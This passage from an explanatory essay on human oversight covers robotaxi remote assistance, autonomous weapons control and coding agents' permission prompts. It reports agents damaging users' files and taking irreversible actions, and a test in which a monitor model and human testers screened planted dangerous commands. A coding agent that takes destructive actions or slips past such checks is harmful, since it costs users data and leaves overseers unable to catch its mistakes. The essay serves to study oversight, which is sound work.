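The staffing also limits how much help the cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Divided among 400,000 rides, that is about 106 seconds a ride, including time spent waiting for requests and dealing with collisions. This is too short to drive a taxi across a city, so if Waymo's figures are right, its staff cannot be secretly driving the cars. The assistants would have time to answer several short questions on every ride, but they could just as well be answering one question every hundred rides.

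Messages also take time to travel. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. The distance a car covers in that time is its speed multiplied by the delay. The last column of the table assumes a person takes five seconds to look at the scene and answer.

| Speed | In 150 milliseconds | In 250 milliseconds | In 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
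| 2 mph | 0.13 m | 0.22 m | 4.5 m |
| 10 mph | 0.67 m | 1.1 m | 22 m |
| 65 mph | 4.4 m | 7.3 m | 145 m |

A remote driver would face the delay twice, because the picture has to reach the driver and the command has to get back to the car. At 65 mph with the longer delay, the car would travel 14.5 metres before it began to respond, even if the driver reacted instantly. Waymo says it does not use remote driving because remote driving is sensitive to delay.

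Network delay matters much less in remote assistance than the time a person needs to think. At 65 mph, moving the assistants from the Philippines to Michigan would reduce the distance a car travels during the network delay by about 6 metres, but the car travels 145 metres while an assistant considers the question. An assistant in either place would be too slow to prevent a sudden collision, and Waymo says it did not design its requests for assistance for that purpose.

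### When a distant person drives

Tesla has run driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, since June 2025. It told Markey in a letter that its remote staff can change a car's path, nudge it forwards or backwards, restart its systems and alter its destination. If everything else fails, they can drive the car remotely, but they can take over only if its software grants them access and it is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph. They cannot drive it faster than 10 mph. Tesla says that remote driving is rare, and that it lets staff move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

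Waymo has a tool that comes close to this. If a car stops in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee in the United States can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. In February Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

Remote driving can free a stuck car when advice can't, but it could also let an intruder take control. Aurora designed its trucks so that neither its staff nor an intruder could steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. If a remote assistant doesn't respond, the truck has to handle the situation on its own, for example by pulling off the freeway.

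### The number the companies would not give

Senator Edward J. Markey asked each of seven autonomous vehicle companies 14 questions, including how often people intervene, where they work, what qualifications they have, how long messages take and how the company secures the connection. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office, reports that all seven refused to say how often their cars get help. Waymo was the only one with assistants abroad, and the only one with a large share of staff who did not hold an American driving licence. Markey then asked the road safety regulator, NHTSA, to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

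Nobody can judge how autonomous a car is without knowing how much input people give it. Suppose two companies have equally good crash records, but one company's cars need an answer from a remote assistant every 5 miles and the other's every 5,000. A passenger might not notice any difference, but the first company would need far more staff as it grew, and a phone network failure would disrupt its cars much more.

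Waymo told Markey that the number of requests per mile had fallen over time, but gave neither the rate nor the size of the fall. It also argued that the number of requests is not a good guide to how well its software drives, because a car may send a request when it could proceed confidently without help, and usually resolves the question before anyone answers. That is a fair objection to counting requests, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions changed the car's plan, which would exclude questions the car resolved alone. Waymo withheld that figure too, calling it a trade secret that would help its competitors.

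Motional disclosed a little more, saying that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. These percentages don't show whether the total number of remote interactions rose or fell, though the cars may well have improved.

Markey's concern about delay is less convincing. His office found average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave a figure, and warned that even a millisecond could matter in a dangerous situation. But the research it cites, which suggests that 300 milliseconds can be dangerous, is about remote driving, and his office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. Its concern about licences is more convincing, because an assistant may have to interpret a local traffic rule. Waymo requires its Philippine assistants to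 hold a Philippine licence and says it trains them on local road rules.

### The school bus in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. But NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by American transport safety investigators, describes a car that followed such advice.

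On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car had gone by, an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and there was no crash.

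Markey's office asked whether the assistant had an American licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation because the assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines. A slow connection also seems unlikely because the stop arms were still out when the car set off, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them.

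The incident suggests a limit on a car's ability to reject an assistant's mistakes. If an assistant proposes a path through a cyclist, the car can detect the cyclist and reject the path. In Austin, the car requested help because it had not determined whether the bus was loading. It could have rejected the assistant's answer only if it had other evidence that the bus was loading. The car relied too readily on a person, which is the reverse of automation bias.

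A better rule might have helped. Waymo could, for example, have required a second opinion before letting a car drive on after it had stopped for a possible school bus. Waiting needlessly behind a parked bus would delay the car by a minute, but a wrong "No" could lead to a child's death.

Waymo's software was also a weak point. In December 2025 the company had recalled 3,067 cars to update it. According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo said a software problem had contributed to cars slowing or stopping for school buses and then driving on. The Austin school district had counted five incidents in November alone, after an earlier update. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one more, on 25 March. The investigators have not yet determined the cause of the January incident.

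### Crews, police and passengers

Some problems need a person at the scene. Waymo has a team of senior assistants in the United States who respond to collisions, talk to passengers and the police, and arrange towing. Motional sends field staff to a car that nobody can free remotely. Riders in Tesla's taxis can also call for help and speak to an operator, who might not otherwise know that anything was wrong.

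Police officers and firefighters have also ended up doing some of this work. *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, a statement from the office of a California state senator, describes a driverless car stranded near a grass fire in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about half an hour to get into the car and move it.

That December, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and about 1,500 Waymos reportedly stalled, according to the statement. Emergency workers who tried to contact the companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. One assistant for 43 cars can be enough only if the cars seldom need help at the same time. If 1,500 cars each needed one minute from a team of 70, the last would wait more than 20 minutes, and longer if the assistants had other work. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's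 *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) notes that the cars eventually finished their trips and that Waymo has since updated them to cope better with blackouts.

People with no role in the system can also stop the cars. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone, which costs only a few dollars, on its bonnet. This could be seen as an example of what Giddens called the dialectic of control.

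### The freeway ban

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working.

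Waymo had already stopped using freeways in May that year, after several of its cars drove into closed sections. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported their return in July. After the November ban, Waymo also suspended freeway driving in its other markets. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas where it had been using freeways, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said the encounters with the construction zone had caused no injuries or collisions. Its cars still drive on ordinary streets in California, and the freeway ban lasts until Waymo satisfies the department that it has fixed the problem.

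Remote assistance is a weak safeguard against this kind of mistake because the car has to request it, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one would not by itself trigger a request. Neither the department nor Waymo told the Associated Press whether any of the cars in November had requested help. If a car had done so at 65 mph and an assistant had taken five seconds to answer, the car would have travelled another 145 metres by then, unless it had slowed down.

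California's department could impose a ban this narrow because rules it adopted in April 2026 let it restrict the number of cars, the hours, the area or the type of road. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. When cars from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, blocked emergency workers in 2023, the department instead got the company to agree to halve its fleet.

### New rules for the people behind the cars

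California has also passed a law that will require companies to dispatch a technician immediately when a driverless car crashes or blocks a road. It became law on 30 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 1246*, 2026) and takes effect in July 2028. Until then, companies have no duty to send anyone to the scene (Conklin, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, 2026). Under the new law, a court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

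The law requires remote drivers to be in the United States and to hold a licence valid in California. It does not require this of remote assistants, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed, covered assistants too. The text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) still includes a finding from that version that people who provide "remote input" must be in the country, but no rule puts it into effect. The narrower rule makes sense if delay is the concern, because delay matters far more for remote drivers than for assistants.

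In an April 2026 comment, *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the Reason Foundation objected that the bill set rigid requirements when regulators should judge companies by results. Regulators could do that more easily if the companies published more of their results.

Congress has considered stricter limits on where remote staff for driverless trucks can work. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) reported in May on a bill that would require both remote assistants and remote drivers for these trucks to be in the United States. Markey has promised legislation on assistants' location and qualifications, delays and reporting.

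The company is responsible for a driverless car's offences. Since January 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to its manufacturer, which normally has 72 hours to pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. A bill in Congress would similarly give the manufacturer a human driver's usual duties, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. Under either approach, the company can't blame a passenger for failing to watch the road, as Tesla could blame McGee.

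### Advice or hidden labour

Waymo says the car is in control and remote assistants only advise it. Its message delays support this claim for moment-to-moment driving, and so does its staffing, since 70 people could not steer 3,000 cars. The car's software also determines when to request help and can reject the advice.

Critics reply that the companies sell autonomy while relying on workers whom passengers never see, much like the ghost workers who check Uber drivers' selfies. One word from a remote assistant in Michigan was enough to make a stationary car in Austin drive past a school bus. The assistant had a good deal of control at that moment, even though the software drove the car.

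These workers have little control over their own jobs. Waymo judges its assistants on accuracy and speed, and suspends their certification as soon as they make a mistake. An assistant under time pressure may answer before looking properly, though nothing published suggests that this happened in Austin.

Waymo's strongest evidence is its safety record. It told Markey that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had been in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This is Waymo's own comparison, and it probably reveals little about freeway safety, because its driverless taxis began to use freeways widely only in 2025. But the gap is large, and passengers have good reason to care more about it than about who assisted the car remotely.

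The cars' record doesn't show how autonomous they are, because it measures the software and the remote assistants together. The companies say that their cars would remain safe without the assistants. This may be true, since a car can stay safe by pulling over and remaining there, but the companies have not published the figures that would show whether the cars could also finish their trips.

California's new reporting rules will not fill this gap. Companies must report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and someone has to retrieve it or drive it away, but not when an assistant's suggestion gets the car moving again.

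## Weapons that select and attack targets

United Nations guidance defines an *autonomous weapon* as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much control people must keep over such weapons and when they must exercise it. A driverless taxi that can't interpret a street can stop and wait for advice, but a crew that may be under missile attack has no such safe default, because waiting can be as deadly as acting.

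### Before, during and after an attack

Before a weapon is used, a commander can limit the types of target, the area and the length of the mission. At the moment of attack, an operator can approve or veto the strike. Afterwards, investigators can establish what happened, engineers can change the settings, and courts or superiors can hold people responsible. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that a UN expert group has accepted that effective control can come from limits on the weapon and on where it operates, not only from direct manual control.

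Control before use can therefore survive when control at the moment of attack has gone. Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to destroy tanks in a valley, and nobody can recall it. Tractors also use the valley, and the software mistakes a small fraction of them for tanks. The chance that it mistakes at least one is roughly:

p = 1 − (1 − e)^(r·T)

Here e is the chance of mistaking any one tractor, r is the number of tractors that pass each hour, and T is the length of the mission in hours. If two tractors pass each hour and the software mistakes one in 50, a 24-hour mission has a 62% chance of at least one mistake, while a 20-minute mission has a chance of about 1.3%. The commander can't veto an attack in either case, but choosing the shorter mission removes most of the risk.

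This works only while the commander's information stays accurate. If refugees start using the valley after the launch, the limits are out of date and nobody can change them. Puscas sees this as a main reason for letting operators monitor a weapon and intervene.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires interceptors at them. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against *anti-radiation missiles*, which home in on radar.

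Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile crew shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an *identification friend or foe* (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

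The computer had assigned the symbol based on the object's flight path and missing IFF reply. The army had programmed it with criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The missile battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used.

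The crew also could not easily check with anyone else, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. According to FlightGlobal, a separate American report described the operators as newly trained and said the Tornado was 25 km away when they fired.

In a second incident, a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* (The Register, 2004). This time the system had apparently classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed both shootdowns and concluded that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic".

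The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could have refused. The British inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But they would have had to doubt the only evidence they had, knowing that they might die if the symbol was right. People usually develop automation bias without being taught it, but the army came close to teaching it to Patriot crews by training them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

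The crew might have hesitated if they had known how likely a false alarm was. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the first 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles. If the software mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the alarms would be false. An alarm for an anti-radiation missile deserved even more suspicion, because the Defense Science Board mentions no actual attack by one. The crew had trained to recognise threats in general but had not practised spotting false alarms.

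The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control over the Patriot's main actions. It acknowledged that heavy missile attacks would need an automatic design, but Iraq launched few attacks and many friendly aircraft were flying. More control would have done little for this crew without better information. To improve that information, the board also called for repairs to the IFF system and for air-defence units to share what they could see.

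The British inquiry listed eight contributing factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and the route assigned to the Tornado. All eight were already in place when the symbol appeared. The deaths therefore resulted mostly from failures of control before the weapon was used, even though a person made the last decision.

The crew had followed their rules of engagement, and Caplin (2004), the defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said no single cause was to blame. This was fairer to the crew than making them a moral crumple zone, but it is hard to name anyone who should answer for two deaths when eight factors each contributed a little. The inquiry's more tangible result was a list of fixes, including an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

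### What the American directive requires

The main American policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive's definitions, quoted in DefenseScoop (2023), classify a weapon by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can select and attack targets without further input after someone activates it, even if an operator can override it. A weapon with a person on the loop therefore counts as autonomous, while a homing missile that locks on after launch to a target its operator chose counts as semi-autonomous.

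Most of the directive's rules concern control before a weapon is used. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get more input from the operator. Its displays must make clear which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it.

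Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this senior review. One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only *materiel* targets, meaning equipment and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. But the exemption relies heavily on correct classification, and the Tornado was classified as a missile when it was an aircraft with two people aboard.

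The directive binds only the Defense Department. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic notes that it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border forces. The directive is also the department's own policy, not an act of Congress, so a later defense secretary can rewrite it.

### "Appropriate" or "meaningful"

Campaigners prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British group Article 36 introduced. Philosophers later gave it the tracking and tracing conditions, but as Puscas notes, it remains legally and practically ambiguous. When the UN expert group adopted guiding principles by consensus in 2019, it chose the vaguer term "human-machine interaction". The United States has kept its own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, this phrase has been central to the American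 position at the UN, and the Pentagon deliberately left it unchanged when it revised the directive. Human Rights Watch (2023) called that a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity.

"Appropriate" human judgement and "meaningful" human control are different requirements. Judgement can end before the weapon is launched. A commander who sends a drone into a valley for 20 minutes has exercised judgement about the target, the place and the time, but has no control over the drone once it is flying. "Appropriate" also allows the amount of judgement to vary with the weapon and the situation, and at the moment of attack the appropriate amount could be none. "Meaningful" implies a minimum, although nobody has settled what it is.

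Supporters of the American phrase can reply that a fixed minimum would be a mistake, because a crew facing 50 incoming missiles can't consider each one. But the campaigners' phrase has an advantage in cases like the Tornado. A rule that merely required a human decision would have been satisfied, because a person decided to fire. That person had a minute and relied on the machine's identification of the target, which would be much harder to call meaningful control.

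### A ban or regulated use

Advocates of new law differ in their aims. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, appealed to states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

The case for a ban is strongest for weapons that target people. A tank remains a lawful target until somebody destroys or abandons it, but a soldier can stop being one by surrendering, which may take a second and look much like reaching for a weapon. Another argument for a ban is that a court may find nobody guilty if the commander could not have foreseen an attack and no programmer chose the victim.

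Supporters of a ban also doubt that supervision can make up for autonomy. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), by Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, compares today's operators with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of nuclear attack to be a false alarm. Petrov had 30 minutes, they write, while modern systems can decide in milliseconds. The one minute available to the Patriot crew was not enough.

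Supporters of regulated use point to missile defence. The nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged in 2003 caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces, and in a heavier attack, waiting for a person to approve every interceptor could have led to deaths. People also make the mistakes that critics fear from machines. In a third friendly-fire incident that year, an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy one. The laws of war already forbid attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, whatever weapon is used.

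Campaigners can accept most of the argument about missile defence, since a ban on targeting people would not cover interceptors. They answer the point about human error by noting that a software fault, unlike a pilot's mistake, is present in every copy. As for existing law, most governments at the 2026 talks held that it was not written with automated targeting decisions in mind, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

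Opponents of a ban have two good replies. Attacks on equipment are hard to separate from attacks on people, because most tanks and aircraft have people inside. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a single software setting might determine whether a drone waits for an operator's approval, and inspectors could not tell from the outside how it was set. Supporters can answer that a law still influences what armies buy and train for, even if some cheat.

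In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. On balance, missile defence is a strong argument for allowing some autonomy, but only against fast objects, near something worth defending, and for a short time. It gives little support for using a drone to search a town for people.

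### Drones that finish an attack alone

In current wars, these definitions matter most for small attack drones. An operator usually steers one by watching its video, so an enemy who jams the radio link can make it miss. Jamming has given both sides in the war between Russia and Ukraine a reason to add software that locks on to a target and completes the attack without the link. If the drone loses contact 500 metres from a lorry and flies at 25 metres a second, nobody controls it for the last 20 seconds. If a child climbs into the lorry during that time, the operator can't call off the attack and may not see the child.

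Under the American definitions, this drone is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the lorry. If it flew to an area and selected a lorry itself, it would be autonomous. The two cases are hard to tell apart on battlefield video because they may look identical.

Public statements often fail to distinguish weapons that select targets themselves from software that helps people select them. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that armies were deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield, "including AI in the targeting cycle". That description covers both a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself and software that suggests targets to an officer, who then decides. It is good evidence that armies use AI in attacks, but not that they routinely let drones choose whom to kill.

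The United States is reorganising its forces around such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on plans for a new command that defence secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

### The 2026 talks in Geneva

The UN expert group has met formally since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The convention's members act by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Their review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating a binding treaty.

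Support looked broad beforehand. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a Peruvian ambassador had proposed finishing a draft by 2028, and that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject in late October. By the middle of the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour, although Jurist says that total includes states that were only open to negotiating.

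The United States wanted voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law was enough. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the draft changed on the final night of talks. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, it called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

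The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference defended this as a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Committing states to produce a text is some progress, but Russia and the United States can each veto a binding version in 2028, just as they could in 2026. Governments that want a treaty soon will therefore probably have to negotiate one elsewhere, without the countries whose weapons worry them most.

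### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies software can also set limits before use. In 2026, the American AI company Anthropic was willing to let the military use its Claude models, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026) reports that the dispute ended a $200 million contract.

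The two positions differed in substance because "every lawful use" could include attacks that no person approved. Neither the directive nor any treaty requires a person to approve each attack. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that governments, not suppliers, should decide how a country fights. Anthropic can reply that a supplier knows its own product's weaknesses and may refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe.

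Besides cancelling the deal, the government then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and did not reflect a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. Lin permanently blocked these measures but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

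A month later, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The two decisions may not conflict as much as they seem to, because the September ruling probably came in a different case. Fortune's *Judge* (2026), an Associated Press story on Lin's ruling, mentions a separate, narrower case that Anthropic had pending before the federal appeals court in Washington, and four weeks would be very quick for an appeal against Lin's decision.

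Even a complete victory in court would have given Anthropic control over only its own product. It can refuse to let Claude select targets without a person, but the Pentagon can buy a model from a competitor that accepts every lawful use.

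## Software agents that ask for permission

Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude to kill without human involvement. In software development, where people can undo most mistakes, it now encourages customers to stop approving Claude's actions one by one.

A *coding agent* is a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Before it does something that might cause damage, it can show a *permission prompt*, which asks the user to approve the action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, did this by default until August 2026. The user was in the loop in the strict sense, at level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, because the agent waited for an answer.

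### From a goal to an action

The user of a coding agent describes a goal in ordinary language. The model interprets the goal and makes a plan. Other software uses tools to carry it out, and the model revises the plan when errors or new information come in. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, point out that users of such a system delegate discretion as well as action. The underwater arm followed a program somebody had written for removing a nut, whereas an agent also has to work out how to do the job.

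Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop's order page is slow and fix it. Before the agent starts, the developer can set limits, for example by letting it change the shop's code but not the customer database. The agent then reads the code and proposes a plan, perhaps to keep a copy of the price list in memory so that the page doesn't fetch it every time. The developer can approve this plan or ask for another. While it works, the agent may show a permission prompt before it runs a script, and the developer can refuse. The developer can also interrupt at any time, for example if the agent starts rewriting the payment page. At the end, the developer can compare the old and new code, run tests and try the page.

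People mostly decide what the agent should do and leave the method to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attribute each meaningful decision to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A typical session contained about four instructions, and each led to around ten actions. Approving every action would therefore mean answering about 40 prompts a session, or somewhat fewer because Claude Code can read a project's files without asking.

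Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects and compared what they did with Sheridan's account of supervisory control. Sheridan separated planning from teaching because a supervisor first chose a strategy and then translated it into commands the machine could execute. With a coding agent, a plan in plain language already serves as the instruction. The developers also described a stage missing from Sheridan's account, in which they left the agent running and did something else. One planned the next job, and another sometimes watched YouTube. With the same agent and settings, a developer can be on the loop or out of it, depending on whether they follow the agent's work.

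Many developers put most of their effort into the plan, hoping to have less to monitor and correct later. But one of the 19 developers said a plan never captured everything they intended. The agent guessed at whatever was missing, and the developer could see those guesses only in the finished work.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to more than 40%. Users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns (a turn is the stretch of work between when Claude starts and when it stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

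Automatic approval and interruption both increase as users gain experience. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, and seldom needs to interrupt. With automatic approval on, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent before it finishes. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in.

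Anthropic also mentions other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. New users approved actions by hand partly because that was the default setting, and some may have taken a while to change it. People who disliked the tool presumably gave up long before their 750th session, so experienced users differ from new ones in more than experience. The two trends also don't establish that the people who stopped approving actions were the ones who interrupted more.

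Interrupting is a poor substitute for refusing a dangerous action. People interrupted Claude most often, in 32% of cases, to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, they interrupted because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic lists five common reasons, and none is that Claude was about to cause damage. A command that deletes a folder may also finish before anyone has read it.

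This matters less if somebody can restore the folder. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The risk from any single action is therefore low, but at that rate an agent that takes ten actions per instruction would do something irreversible about once every 13 instructions.

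### Why people approve almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. The company acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks the high approval rate suggests many users approve prompts without reading them.

The rate alone cannot show this. It depends on three quantities:

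approval rate = d·(1 − c) + (1 − d)·(1 − f)

When nearly all of an agent's requests are safe, a user's approval rate is almost no guide to whether they refuse the dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A vigilant user refuses every dangerous request, and also 2.9% of the safe ones because they would rather do the job differently. A second user approves every dangerous request and refuses 3% of the safe ones for the same reason. Both users approve 97.0% of all requests.

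The figure for plans is better evidence that users can be critical, but many of the rejections are probably ordinary revisions, because a user rejects a plan in Claude Code by choosing to keep planning and telling Claude what to change. A plan also covers a whole job and contains more to disagree with than a single command does.

Plans also give people more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of how agents ask for approval, finds that plans and previews of changed files are the most informative, while the typical prompt is a raw command on one line. Someone asked to let an agent run a project's setup script can't tell from that line what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports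 the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not made the command's effect clear.

Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue than the approval rate. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. These rules also make the 97% approval rate look slightly worse, because they remove many routine requests, so the ones people still judge are less routine.

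A rule of this kind may not reflect what its author wants. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they respond to permission requests. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may come from fatigue. They also recommend separating two kinds of refusal. If a developer refuses to let an agent delete a file, the agent cannot tell from a simple "no" whether the developer objects to that deletion or to the whole approach.

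### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

To measure whether people notice danger, researchers have to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

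Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, a second model that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the check stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the check alone stopped 800 and people alone stopped 6, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check stopped the command | Check allowed the command | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
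| **Person stopped the command** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved the command** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

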